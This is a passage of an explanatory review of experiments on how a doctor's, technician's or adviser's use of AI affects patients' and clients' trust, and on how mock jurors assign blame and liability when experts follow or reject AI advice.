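Among women who read the sepsis story, AI use significantly lowered ratings of competence, from 6.0 to 5.4, and integrity, from 6.5 to 5.8. Men's ratings did not change significantly. Zondag and colleagues suggest that the women may have been more averse to risk or more aware of gender bias in AI. But this finding comes from 94 women, and the researchers tested five participant characteristics against three ratings in two stories. With that many comparisons, one or two would probably look significant by chance. Chen and Cui, who had a much larger sample, found a similar aversion in men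 and women.

### Why a patient might mind

Doctors at the Dutch hospital expected AI to raise doubts about their competence. Some told the researchers that using such a system could make them look dependent on it. Part of Chen and Cui's data fits this. In a statistical analysis, trust in Doctor M as a professional accounted for about two-thirds of the drop in intention to seek help when the doctor used AI. But participants answered the trust and intention questions in the same short survey, so the analysis can't show that one caused the other.

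Doubt about competence also doesn't explain why administrative AI in the advertisements lowered ratings of trustworthiness and empathy, and lowered them somewhat more than ratings of competence. Part of the drop may reflect a general bad impression, since Hendriks and colleagues found that a fault in one quality lowers ratings of the others. But if patients simply thought less of a doctor who needs help, help from an expert colleague or from AI that highlights features should also have lowered ratings, and neither did.

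Many of the German participants feared that the AI would bias the doctor. They worried that a busy doctor would pass on a wrong suggestion or stop looking carefully. This fear would explain why timing mattered, because an AI can't influence an assessment the doctor has already made. It would also explain why highlighting, which leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, was more acceptable.

The timing result has other explanations, though. A doctor who announces a diagnosis before looking at the AI's output also shows that they can make one without it, and gives the patient something closer to two independent opinions. So the result could equally reflect doubts about competence. Researchers could test this by having the doctor see the AI's suggestion first and then explain the evidence in the images in detail, which would demonstrate skill without protecting the doctor's judgement from the AI.

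People sometimes prefer that a doctor follow a computer's advice. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023), in *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, asked 730 British adults to imagine seeing a doctor about stomach pain and constipation. In every version, a computer program recommended a test to rule out a serious disease. Before learning what was wrong, participants were more satisfied if the doctor followed the recommendation, by about 20 points out of 100 for a non-invasive test and 14 for an invasive one.

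That may still be consistent with a fear of bias. In this story, following the program was the more careful choice, while ignoring it left a serious disease unchecked. The patient also knew what the program had recommended, whereas the German participants didn't know what the AI had suggested or whether the doctor agreed with it, so they had to imagine how it might have affected the decision. Nurek and Kostopoulou included no doctor who worked without the program, so their results don't show whether using it raised or lowered satisfaction overall.

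Patients may also believe that AI can't take account of what is particular about them, which researchers call uniqueness neglect. In Schaffernak and colleagues' second experiment, agreement with statements about the doctor ignoring the patient's circumstances rose from 2.93 without AI to 3.46 when the doctor saw a suggested diagnosis along with the images. That is still below the midpoint of the scale, so the average participant didn't think the doctor would ignore their circumstances. The rise was smaller in the first experiment and was no longer significant when the researchers included people who had misread how the doctor used AI.

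Patients facing a serious decision raised the same concern in interviews, without being prompted by a questionnaire. In *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, most patients worried that AI could not provide empathy or care suited to their own needs and values, and thought their doctors understood their history and preferences better.

This concern overlaps with the fear of bias. An AI that ignores a patient's circumstances does little harm if the doctor considers them anyway, but much more if the doctor accepts its answer. This would explain why participants felt less like a standard case when the doctor judged first (3.07, against 3.46).

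These explanations don't account well for the penalty for administrative AI. Reis and colleagues mention other possible worries, including less time with the doctor, data protection and higher costs. These worries seem more plausible for software that handles records and bills, but the experiment did not ask participants for their reasons.

### What reading a story can reveal

Because the researchers assign the versions at random, they can attribute a difference in ratings to the detail about AI. They couldn't easily do this with a survey of real patients, since doctors who use AI may also be younger, work in richer hospitals or see different kinds of patients.

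But a story makes AI more prominent than it would be in most consultations. A patient in pain may not notice or remember what was on the doctor's screen. Even in Schaffernak and colleagues' first experiment, where participants only had to read, 95 of the 625 who started gave the wrong answer when asked how the doctor had used AI. The researchers left them out of the main analysis, so the results mostly describe people who noticed the AI.

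The doctors in these stories are also strangers. Schaffernak and colleagues set the visits in unfamiliar places, such as a new clinic, so that participants would not think of their own doctors. That makes the comparison cleaner but removes the experience that patients normally use to judge a doctor.

*Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (Stroud, Minteer and colleagues, 2025) describes focus groups about AI in heart care. Participants generally did not expect AI use to change their opinion of their own doctor. Long relationships contributed to their trust in their doctor, and many took AI use as a sign that a doctor was keeping up to date. But participants were predicting their reactions, and people's ratings don't always match their stated views, as Baron and Hershey found with outcome bias.

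The few results from real treatment are more favourable than those from the vignettes. In *Evaluating the Clinical Feasibility of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered, Web-Based Clinical Decision Support*, doctors used an AI system to help treat adults with depression. Six of 13 patients said their relationship with the doctor had improved, and the other seven said it hadn't changed. The study had very few patients and no comparison group, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with the AI. The patients had also agreed to take part in a trial of the system, so they were probably more open to it than most.

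Live consultations with actors avoid some of these problems. In *The impact of a diagnostic decision support system on the consultation*, Porat, Delaney and Kostopoulou (2017) had 34 family doctors see six actors playing patients. The doctors used only their usual records system. On another day, they also used a diagnostic aid and saw six other actors, with cases of similar difficulty. In such consultations, the actors can react to how the doctor actually uses the tool, including how long the doctor looks at the screen. However, they have no illness to worry about and won't need a doctor's care afterward.

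## An experiment on a medical scan, and the two experiments combined

After the advising experiment, in which people played Alex, Kim and colleagues tested whether people trust an expert less after a corrected error when more is at stake than a student's invalid elective. They repeated the advising experiment with an ultrasound scan for deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein of the leg that can kill a patient if it is missed. They then analysed the data from both experiments together, 323 people in all.

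### The scan and the three ways of checking it

The 166 participants, all recruited online, watched a video of a technician scanning a leg and imagined that the leg was theirs. The technician only had to produce images good enough for a specialist to interpret later, so the patient received no diagnosis.

The scan had two checkpoints. In half of the videos the technician made an error at both, either losing sight of the vein or producing a poor image. Each time he went back to the last good point and repeated the step. In the other half he made no errors.

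The videos also differed in how the technician checked his work. Without AI, he stopped at each checkpoint and compared his image with examples of good scans in a reference book. With requested AI, he stopped at each checkpoint and asked an AI system to check the image. With automatic AI, the system monitored the whole scan and gave feedback at each checkpoint without being asked. In both AI versions, a synthetic voice either confirmed that the image was good or described the problem, and this feedback was always correct. Every video ended with a successful scan.

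Someone judging skill might give more credit to the technician with the book, who caught his own errors, than to the technician with automatic AI, who needed a machine to catch his.

A question that checked whether participants had paid attention may have enlarged the error penalty. They answered it just before rating the technician, and those who had seen errors had to recall what went wrong, so the errors were fresh in their minds.

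### Automatic AI and the technician's ratings

Averaged over scans with and without errors, participants rated the expertise of the technician with automatic AI highest, at 5.71 out of 7, compared with 4.99 for the technician who asked the AI and 4.61 for the one who used the book. The gap between automatic AI and the book was 1.11 points (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.58). The gap between automatic and requested AI was also statistically significant, but the gap between requested AI and the book was not.

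| Check | Errors | Perceived expertise (1–7) | General trust (1–100) | Reuse intention (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference book | None | 4.78 | 69.3 | 4.59 |
| Reference book | Two | 4.43 | 64.6 | 4.07 |
| Requested AI | None | 5.41 | 69.8 | 4.67 |
| Requested AI | Two | 4.57 | 67.4 | 4.26 |
| Automatic AI | None | 6.17 | 86.5 | 6.21 |
| Automatic AI | Two | 5.26 | 73.7 | 4.86 |

The type of check also significantly affected people's general trust, their intention to use the technician again, their comfort in relying on him, and their trust in his information. It had no clear effect on perceived integrity or benevolence, which makes sense if people mostly took it as evidence about his skill.

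The flawless technician who used the book received surprisingly low ratings. On all three measures in the table, he scored slightly below the technician who made two errors under automatic AI. The gaps are small and nobody tested this comparison, but looking something up twice seems to have lowered his ratings about as much as making two errors that the AI had to correct.

These results are also more favourable to AI than those of most of the vignette studies, in which a doctor's use of AI often lowered ratings. But those studies usually compared a doctor who used AI with one who worked without consulting anything, whereas every technician in the ultrasound study stopped to consult something, including the one without AI.

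### The error penalty across both fields

The advising data come from 157 people in the study that Kim, Draper and colleagues (2026) first described in *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows*. In that study, Sophia worked without AI, asked an AI system to check the schedule, or worked while the system monitored the session and flagged mistakes unasked. In the combined data, errors significantly lowered all eight ratings of the human expert, even after a correction for testing eight outcomes.

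| Rating of the human expert | No error | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived expertise | 5.81 | 5.05 |
| Perceived integrity | 6.10 | 5.68 |
| Perceived benevolence | 5.91 | 5.58 |
| "Is trustworthy" | 5.90 | 5.29 |
| Good feeling when relying on the expert | 5.63 | 4.76 |
| Trust in the expert's information | 5.87 | 5.21 |
| General trust (1–100) | 79.3 | 68.2 |
| Reuse intention | 5.64 | 4.63 |

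Ratings of expertise fell by about three-quarters of a point, and ratings of integrity and benevolence fell by less than half a point each. Losing sight of a vein isn't dishonest or unkind, so the two smaller drops may mostly reflect a generally worse impression of the expert. The error accounted for about 9% of the variation in expertise ratings on the partial measure and 2% of the variation in benevolence ratings.

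Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between the two fields in the size of the penalty on any of the eight ratings. They note that this doesn't show the penalties are equal, and the averages for general trust support this caution. Across the three versions, an error lowered trust in the adviser by about 15 points on average and trust in the technician by about 7, though the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.083).

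If the difference is real, it contradicts the natural guess that people lose more trust after an error when their health is at stake. But the two experiments used different people, who were not randomly assigned to advising or medicine, and the experiments differed in more than the stakes. One was an interactive chat with a female adviser, and the other was a video of a male technician. The adviser, Sophia, also overlooked a rule she was supposed to know, while even a competent technician could lose a vein for a moment. The technician's error should therefore reduce a reasonable client's trust less.

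### Ratings of the AI and the team

The 219 people who saw an AI in either experiment also rated the AI and the team. Errors by the human significantly lowered ratings on all three statements about trust in the human. They had no detectable effect on ratings for any of the three statements about the AI (*p* = 0.58 to 0.94). Ratings of the team fell a little, but not significantly (*p* = 0.06 to 0.15).

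Without a direct test, these results don't show that errors hurt trust in the human more than trust in the AI. For example, if errors lowered the human's rating by 0.6 points and the AI's by 0.3, each with a margin of error of 0.4, only the first drop would be significant. But the difference between the drops would be 0.3, with a margin of error of nearly 0.6 if the two ratings are independent, so the data would be compatible with equal drops.

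The test would subtract each person's rating of the AI from their rating of the human and check whether the difference is smaller among people who saw an error. Kim and colleagues left it out, partly because people who saw no AI could not rate it. But everyone in the AI versions rated the human and the AI on the same three statements, so their data would allow the test. It might well find a smaller difference, since the measured effect on ratings of the AI was close to zero.

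That zero may combine two small changes in opposite directions. In the ultrasound study, people trusted the AI's information slightly more after it had caught errors than after it had confirmed good images (averages of 5.29 against 5.00 with automatic AI, and 5.19 against 4.67 with requested AI). Since the two fields together show almost no change, trust in the AI's information must have dropped slightly in advising. The test for a difference between the fields narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.056). The AI in the ultrasound study possibly gains a little trust by catching errors, but the data don't establish this.

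The AI's ratings in medicine also had room to rise, averaging between 4.4 and 5.1 out of 7 when the technician made no errors. The lack of a gain therefore can't be because people had already given the AI top marks. But there was little reason for its ratings to fall, because the AI performed perfectly whatever the technician did.

In the medical experiment, participants also said how likely they would be to use the AI and the technician-AI pair again. After a flawless scan with automatic AI, the averages were 6.21 for the technician, 5.54 for the pair and 5.32 for the AI. Even after watching the pair succeed, people apparently preferred the technician to the pair. After two errors, the averages were 5.32 for the AI, 5.21 for the pair and 4.86 for the technician. The order changed because the technician's rating dropped, while the AI's stayed the same.

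### Smaller losses and higher final ratings

The two experiments gave different results on whether automatic AI protects an expert from the effects of an error. The table shows the fall in reuse intention for each version, based on the averages Kim and colleagues report for advising and those from the ultrasound study. The last column shows the fall in general trust, where the figure for automatic AI in advising is calculated from the combined averages.

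| Field and check | Reuse, no error | Reuse, after error | Fall in reuse | Fall in general trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising, no AI | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 | 20.6 |
| Advising, requested AI | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 | 16.1 |
| Advising, automatic AI | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 | 9.6 |
| Medicine, reference book | 4.59 | 4.07 | 0.52 | 4.7 |
| Medicine, requested AI | 4.67 | 4.26 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| Medicine, automatic AI | 6.21 | 4.86 | 1.35 | 12.8 |

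In advising, the fall in reuse was smallest with automatic AI, at less than a third of the fall without AI. In medicine, it was largest with automatic AI, at more than twice the fall with the book. General trust followed the same pattern. Someone who read only the advising study might recommend automatic AI because reuse and trust fell less after an error, while someone who looked only at the falls in medicine might advise against it.

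The final ratings were much more consistent across the two experiments. After an error, intention to use the expert again was highest with automatic AI in both fields, followed by requested AI and then no AI. The technician with automatic AI had the largest drop but still ended with the highest rating, because he started more than 1.5 points above the others.

A smaller fall in trust and a higher final rating are different benefits. The fall measures how much the error itself reduces trust, so it shows whether AI lessens the effect of a mistake. The final rating is closer to what a clinic would care about if it wanted patients to come back after a bad scan. If patients at a clinic with the reference book were already reluctant to return, the clinic would gain nothing from their trust falling by only half a point.

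A rating can also fall less after an error because it was lower to begin with. Without AI, the adviser's reuse rating fell 1.36 points further than it did with automatic AI. Of that difference, 0.93 points came from a higher rating with AI after the error, which is a real gain for the adviser. The other 0.43 points, nearly a third of the apparent protection in advising, came from a lower rating with AI when there was no error.

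None of the differences after an error was significant on its own. In the follow-up analysis of the advising experiment, the odds of a higher reuse rating after an error were 2.4 times as great with automatic AI as without AI. In the medical experiment, they were 2.0 times as great with automatic AI as with the book. Both estimates are also compatible with no difference. Kim and colleagues did not pool the two, but a simple weighted average would be about 2.2, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 4.3. This modestly supports a higher final rating with automatic AI, but the comparison was picked out of many after the results were known, so a new experiment would have to confirm it.

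### Reuse after a flawless scan

Reuse intention differed most between the types of check when the technician made no errors. It was 6.21 with automatic AI, compared with 4.67 when he asked the AI and 4.59 when he used the book. Whether this advantage appears specific to flawless medical scans depends on the statistical model used.

The relevant test is a three-way interaction, which shows whether AI's effect on the error penalty differs between advising and medicine. In the main analysis, the interaction narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.054). The *p*-value was 0.044 in a version that allows answers to be more spread out in some groups than in others, and 0.005 and 0.007 in two models that treat the answers as ordered categories.

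The main analysis treats the steps on the seven-point scale as equal, so moving from 6 to 7 counts the same as moving from 3 to 4. The ordered models use only the ranking of the answers and estimate how far apart the steps are. This can matter when many answers are near the top of the scale, as they were for the technician with automatic AI, because a step near the top may then count for more.

The ordered models also have a weakness, because they assume that whatever raises the odds of an answer above 2 raises the odds of an answer above 6 by the same factor. Kim and colleagues did not test this assumption, and one group's ratings give reason to doubt it. Of the 27 people who watched the technician ask the AI and make no errors, 7 gave a reuse rating of 1 or 2 and 14 gave a 6 or 7. The average of 4.67 describes hardly any of them, because asking for a check put some people off badly and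 didn't bother others.

The simpler claim, that people preferred the technician with automatic AI after flawless scans, depends less on the choice of model. Kim and colleagues compared the three types of check within each combination of field and performance, which made 12 comparisons. Only two were significant after correction, both after flawless medical scans, and they were the same two under three different methods. The odds of a higher reuse rating were 7.8 times as high with automatic AI as with the book, and 6.6 times as high as with requested AI. The intervals around those figures are very wide (2.8 to 21 for the first), as expected with fewer than 30 people in each group. Kim and colleagues had not planned these comparisons and treat the whole pattern as exploratory.

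### Visible checking as a rival explanation

Automatic AI may have raised the technician's ratings, or the book and requested AI may have lowered them. In those two versions, the technician visibly stopped twice to check his work, even when nothing was wrong, which he never had to do with automatic AI. A patient could take the stops as a sign that he wasn't sure of himself.

Kim and colleagues suggest something similar for the two AI versions. In optional comments, some participants saw asking the AI as a sign of uncertainty or inexperience, and described automatic AI as a safeguard. Others thought asking was careful and conscientious. The researchers received only a few comments and treat them as anecdotes. They do not apply the idea to the reference book. Doing so is a conjecture that neither experiment was designed to test, but it fits several of the results.

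It would explain why the flawless technician with the book did so badly, and why errors reduced trust so little in the two versions with a visible check. Patients who have already watched the technician hesitate have less confidence left to lose, and they learn less from an error. Under automatic AI, patients see no bad sign before the error.

The comparison with advising fits too, because the large gap between the fields appeared where the technician stopped to look something up and the adviser didn't. The adviser who worked without AI and made no mistakes produced a valid schedule, and people rated her expertise at 6.38. The technician with the book scored 4.78. With automatic AI and no errors, the two were almost level, at 6.01 and 6.17.

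This matters for one of the main findings of the combined analysis, that the effect of the type of check on perceived expertise differed between the fields. The difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests when the analysis included all three types of check, but not when Kim and colleagues left out the versions without AI. The finding therefore depends largely on the version in which the technician had a book, and it may reflect the book more than the medical setting.

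An older experiment supports the idea that visible checking can lower people's opinion of an expert. Johnson, Levenkron and colleagues (1988), in *Does Physician Uncertainty Affect Patient Satisfaction?*, showed each of 304 patients in a hospital waiting area one of five videos. In every video, a doctor advised a woman with a heart murmur to take antibiotics before dental work. The patients then rated the doctor on 19 statements, including whether they would return to him.

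| What the doctor did before prescribing | Satisfaction (1–7) | How unsure he seemed (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Showed no doubt | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Left the room for a minute without saying why | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Said he was unsure and prescribed anyway | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Said he was unsure and looked in a textbook | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Said he was unsure and checked a computer | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Leaving the room, perhaps to look something up, did not lower the doctor's rating. The doctor who opened a textbook in front of the patient was rated lowest, significantly below both the doctor who showed no doubt and the one who used a computer. When Johnson and colleagues adjusted for how unsure the doctor seemed, most of the differences disappeared. The book also came last in the ultrasound study, behind both the machine that the technician had to consult and the one that he didn't have to consult.

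However, the doctors who checked something in front of the patient also said that they were unsure. The doctor who said so but checked nothing scored 4.8, which isn't significantly different from the 4.6 for the doctor who checked a textbook. Admitting doubt may therefore explain most of the drop in scores. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022), a review of 19 studies of how doctors tell patients about doubt, supports this. In several of the studies, patients had less trust or confidence in a doctor who openly admitted not knowing, though others found no such effect. In one survey of 550 patients in England, people regarded looking things up as harmless or even good, but they were describing how they would feel, not reacting to a doctor who had just done it.

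The strongest evidence against the conjecture comes from the advising study. One adviser asked the AI to check a valid schedule in front of the student, and people rated her expertise at 6.13, slightly above the 6.01 for automatic AI. If any visible check made an expert look unsure, she should have scored lower. A plausible but untested explanation is that people see checking a finished schedule as ordinary diligence, but see stopping twice in the middle of a scan as a sign of not knowing how to do it.

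An automatic AI check can also make a human look worse. *The New Social Image* (2026) reports a workplace experiment in which a team leader worked with an AI that was either competent or not, and either spoke up often or held back. Participants described the competent AI that spoke up as "dominant and assertive" and as intruding on the leader's role. They saw the AI as more of a teammate when it held back. The same may not be true of a medical device, because patients may expect it to give alerts.

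The technician produced the image before the AI commented, whether the AI was automatic or requested. The fear that AI will bias an expert, which was common among Schaffernak and colleagues' participants, therefore doesn't explain the gap between the two versions.

Testing a flawless scan in which the technician uses no AI and never stops to check would do much to show whether automatic AI raised the ratings of his expertise or the book and the requests lowered them. If people rated him at about 6.2, as they did with automatic AI, then the book and the requests lowered the other ratings, and automatic AI helped only by removing a visible pause. If they rated him at about 4.8, as they did with the book, then automatic AI makes a technician look more expert. A rating in between would mean that both effects occur.

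A second condition could test whether people dislike the technician's doubt or the pause. The technician would use the book or the AI exactly as before, but would tell the patient at the start that the clinic requires a check at both points of every scan. Kim and colleagues recommend presenting requested checks as routine in this way, and propose comparing them with checks that seem to come from uncertainty. If the announcement raised the ratings to those of automatic AI, a clinic could get the same benefit by making the announcement and having the technician use a book.

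## Experiments on blame and liability when the expert or the AI is wrong

In both of Kim and colleagues' experiments, the AI was always right and the expert's mistakes did no lasting harm. In real cases, however, a patient may die because a radiologist dismissed a correct warning from the software, or because the radiologist and the software both missed a tumour.

Researchers usually study such cases by asking mock jurors to read about a lawsuit and say whether the expert was at fault, or whether a reasonable expert could have done the same. These judgments of blame and liability don't directly show whether a patient would trust the expert next time.

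### Four combinations of advice and decision

Suppose a radiologist checks a brain scan for bleeding with an AI system. The AI can be right or wrong, and the radiologist can follow or reject it. The last column of the table compares this radiologist with one who reached the same conclusion without AI.

| AI | Radiologist | Example | Effect of the AI on blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | The AI flags a bleed and the radiologist reports it | No error to blame anyone for, but perhaps less credit |
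| Right | Rejects it | The AI flags a bleed and the radiologist calls the scan clear | Usually more blame |
| Wrong | Follows it | Both miss the bleed | Somewhat less blame, or no clear change |
| Wrong | Rejects it | The AI misses the bleed and the radiologist reports it | Untested, but no error to blame the radiologist for |

Several experiments compare experts who follow the AI only with experts who reject it, and include no experts working without AI. A doctor who has the AI's advice may face less risk of blame or liability by following it than by rejecting it, but still face at least as much risk as a doctor who never had the advice.

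### Rejecting correct advice

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors and judge a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes two cases. One patient had a brain bleed, and the other had a chest abnormality and died after a delay in treatment. The jurors decided only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient.

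In the brain case, 56.3% of jurors sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, compared with 72.9% when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had missed it. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the AI's correct finding raised the share of jurors siding with the patient by about 17 percentage points. Jurors in the chest case also sided with the patient more often when the AI had found the abnormality (Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*).

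Some extra blame is reasonable when a radiologist misses a bleed that the AI correctly flagged. The warning made the bleed easier to find, so missing it is stronger evidence of carelessness. How much stronger depends on the AI's false alarm rate, because even careful radiologists will dismiss many warnings from a system that is often wrong.

Bernstein's team told some jurors that half of the AI's warnings were false alarms, and jurors who learned the AI's error rates were more lenient. Bernstein thinks people otherwise assume that AI "gets everything perfect". But this figure doesn't obviously help the defence, because it means a flagged scan has a 50% chance of showing a bleed, which is a strong reason to look again.

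The radiologist can also reduce the penalty by reading the scan before seeing the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's team gave 282 mock jurors another version of the brain case. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that made the missed bleed dangerous, and suffered permanent brain damage. 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result in view, compared with 52.9% when he had read it first alone and then again with the AI's result.

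That is close to the 56.3% for the radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, although different people took part. It also resembles the finding by Schaffernak and colleagues that a doctor who judged a case before seeing the AI's diagnosis lost no trust. But reading a scan twice takes more work than reading it once, so jurors may have been rewarding effort. An experiment in which the radiologist reads the scan twice, both times with the AI's result in view, would separate the two explanations. AJMC (2026) points out that no one knows whether a double reading helps when the AI also misses the abnormality.

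Older experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people blame an expert more for rejecting a computer's advice than for never having it. In *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo, 2006), 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates read about a diagnosis that ended badly. They judged a doctor who defied a decision aid to be about as much at fault as one who had used no aid. The medical students were less harsh overall but accurately predicted the undergraduates' judgments.

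Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008), in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, sent a DVD of a malpractice trial to a national sample of people eligible for jury service. Jurors who found the physician's care inadequate gave the harshest punishments to physicians who had used an aid and rejected its recommendation. In a hypothetical lawsuit over a failed audit, jurors likewise held an auditor more responsible for overriding a highly reliable decision aid than for not using one.

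Reliability may explain the disagreement. A reader in 2006 who thought little of diagnostic software had no reason to be shocked when a doctor ignored it, while many people in 2025 probably expected AI to read scans well. If so, the penalty for overruling a correct AI should grow as AI improves.

### Following wrong advice

Following wrong AI advice may reduce an expert's liability, since the software made the same mistake, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that rejecting correct advice increases it. When the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed, 50.0% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 56.3% when no AI was used, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.33). In the chest case, the shares differed by less than two percentage points.

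Pezzo's participants found less fault with a doctor who agreed with the aid, or who followed it against his own opinion, than with a doctor who had no aid. They found no more fault with a doctor who defied the aid than with one who had none. In the study by Bernstein's team, participants judged a doctor more harshly for defying the computer than for working without one, but following it did not clearly make them more lenient. In both studies, participants judged the doctor who went along with the computer less harshly than the one who overruled it.

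Jurors in the radiology experiment were much less likely to side with the patient if the researchers told them that the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong, was 1%. In that group, 34.0% sided with the patient in the brain case and 56.4% in the chest case. They may have reasoned that a bleed missed by such an accurate system must have been very hard to see.

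The figure doesn't support that reasoning, since a false omission rate can be low simply because few patients have a bleed. If 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI finds 10 of them and raises no false alarms, it gives 990 all-clears, of which 10 are wrong. Its false omission rate is about 1%, although it misses half of all bleeds.

In treatment decisions, the AI may recommend something unusual. Legal scholars had warned that doctors who follow such advice would be more exposed to lawsuits, because malpractice law favours standard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 Americans in March 2020, and analysed the responses of 1,356 of them.

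Participants read a story in which a hospital's AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient. The AI is therefore wrong whenever the doctor follows it and right whenever the doctor rejects it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision.

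### The same case in the United States and Germany

American juries hear experts hired by each side, then decide whether a doctor was negligent. German courts appoint their own medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. Doctors who overrule AI might therefore be found negligent less often in Germany, if other doctors are more willing than laypeople to side with a colleague over an AI.

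*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers collected in 2023 and 2024 from 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 doctors at four German university hospitals. All three groups got the same story, but the doctors imagined that they were the medical expert in the lawsuit, and the laypeople that they were jurors.

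The table sorts the average ratings by the dose the patient received. This separates the effect of the AI's agreement from the effect of standard treatment.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| Americans, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
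| German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, which must be a misprint on a seven-point scale.)

In 2020, the AI's agreement raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points regardless of the dose, compared with 0.68 points for giving the standard dose. Americans apparently cared more about whether the AI agreed with the doctor than about whether the treatment was standard.

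When the AI recommends the standard dose, a doctor who rejects it loses both the AI's support and the protection of standard care, and the rating falls sharply. A doctor who rejects an unusual dose also loses the AI's support but gains the protection of standard care, so the ratings for accepting and rejecting are much closer. In 2020, accepting the unusual dose was still rated about half a point higher. Rejecting unusual AI advice did not protect the doctor, although the legal scholars had expected it to.

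By 2023, the AI's agreement changed American participants' ratings by only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. Tacconelli and colleagues present their result as a replication, and the four ratings are in the same order, but the size of the effect matters to a doctor deciding whether to overrule the software. Public opinion may have changed, or the difference may come from the sample. The researchers used a different survey company and excluded nearly half of the Americans they recruited, mostly for not finishing or for failing attention checks.

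The German doctors rated a colleague's decision to reject standard AI advice 0.72 points below a decision to accept it, a statistically significant difference. For nonstandard advice, the difference was 0.28 points and not significant. Tacconelli and colleagues call those two ratings equivalent, but their limit for equivalence was half a standard deviation, and the data are compatible with a gap of up to 0.67 points. AI support seemed to help most when a doctor had given an unusual dose (6.07 with it, 5.31 without).

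The American finding therefore seems to hold where medical experts shape the verdict, at least for this one scenario. The doctors were also more lenient overall than either group of laypeople. Court-appointed experts may be stricter, since they usually have more specialised knowledge and more experience of lawsuits than the average doctor at a teaching hospital.

None of the 2023 ratings fell below the midpoint of 4, even for a nonstandard dose given against the AI's advice. The average participant thought a careful doctor could have made any of these decisions. The ratings therefore measure differences in legal exposure, not how often a doctor would lose the case. Neither experiment included a doctor without AI, so they can't show whether having the system raises or lowers a doctor's risk in a lawsuit.

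Actual law is less favorable than mock jurors to a doctor who follows AI advice. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts still hold the professional responsible for the final decision when AI only advises. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that a clinician may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for disregarding a right one. Mock jurors treat disregarding a right recommendation as worse. Their leniency toward experts who follow wrong advice may not extend to advice that the expert could easily have checked, and judges have sanctioned lawyers for citing AI-invented cases in court filings.

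### When the expert is right

An expert who follows correct advice usually isn't blamed, so the AI can affect credit more than blame. In a smaller experiment by Pezzo, 59 undergraduates read about a doctor who made a correct or an incorrect diagnosis, with or without a decision aid. They judged the incorrect diagnosis less harshly when the doctor made it with the aid, but they also judged the correct one less favourably.

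Part of the protection that automatic AI appeared to give experts in the advising experiment came from the same pattern. A client who attributes part of the work to a computer has less reason to praise the expert for success or blame them for failure.

The AI may receive some of the missing credit. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes driving experiments in which people insisted that AI assistants were only tools but held them partly responsible for what happened to the driver, more so for good outcomes than for bad ones. They did not assign responsibility in this way to an instrument without AI. Responsibility for a success isn't the same as trust, though, and in Kim and colleagues' experiments, people did not clearly trust the AI more after it caught the expert's errors.

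None of these experiments includes an expert who correctly overrules a wrong AI, partly because they are about lawsuits, and a patient whose doctor caught the AI's mistake has nothing to sue over. But this case most clearly shows the value of having an expert. A patient who learned that the radiologist had found a bleed the AI missed might trust the radiologist more than if there had been no AI.

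However, the patient would have to learn that the AI was wrong. Until then, the patient can't tell whether the expert was right to reject its advice. In the British study by Nurek and Kostopoulou, people who did not yet know the diagnosis were less satisfied with a doctor who ignored the computer's recommendation. If the patient is harmed for an unrelated reason, outcome bias could lead jurors to conclude that the AI had been right.

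### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators can protect automated systems from blame, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) summarise her term "moral crumple zone" as the excessive responsibility that falls on the nearest human operator. People blame the operator for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent, rather than the technology or the companies behind it.

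If this applies to advice, clients are likely to blame a doctor or an adviser for the AI's mistakes even when the expert had little chance to catch them. Blaming a radiologist for ignoring a correct warning is different, because the radiologist had the information and the authority to act on it.

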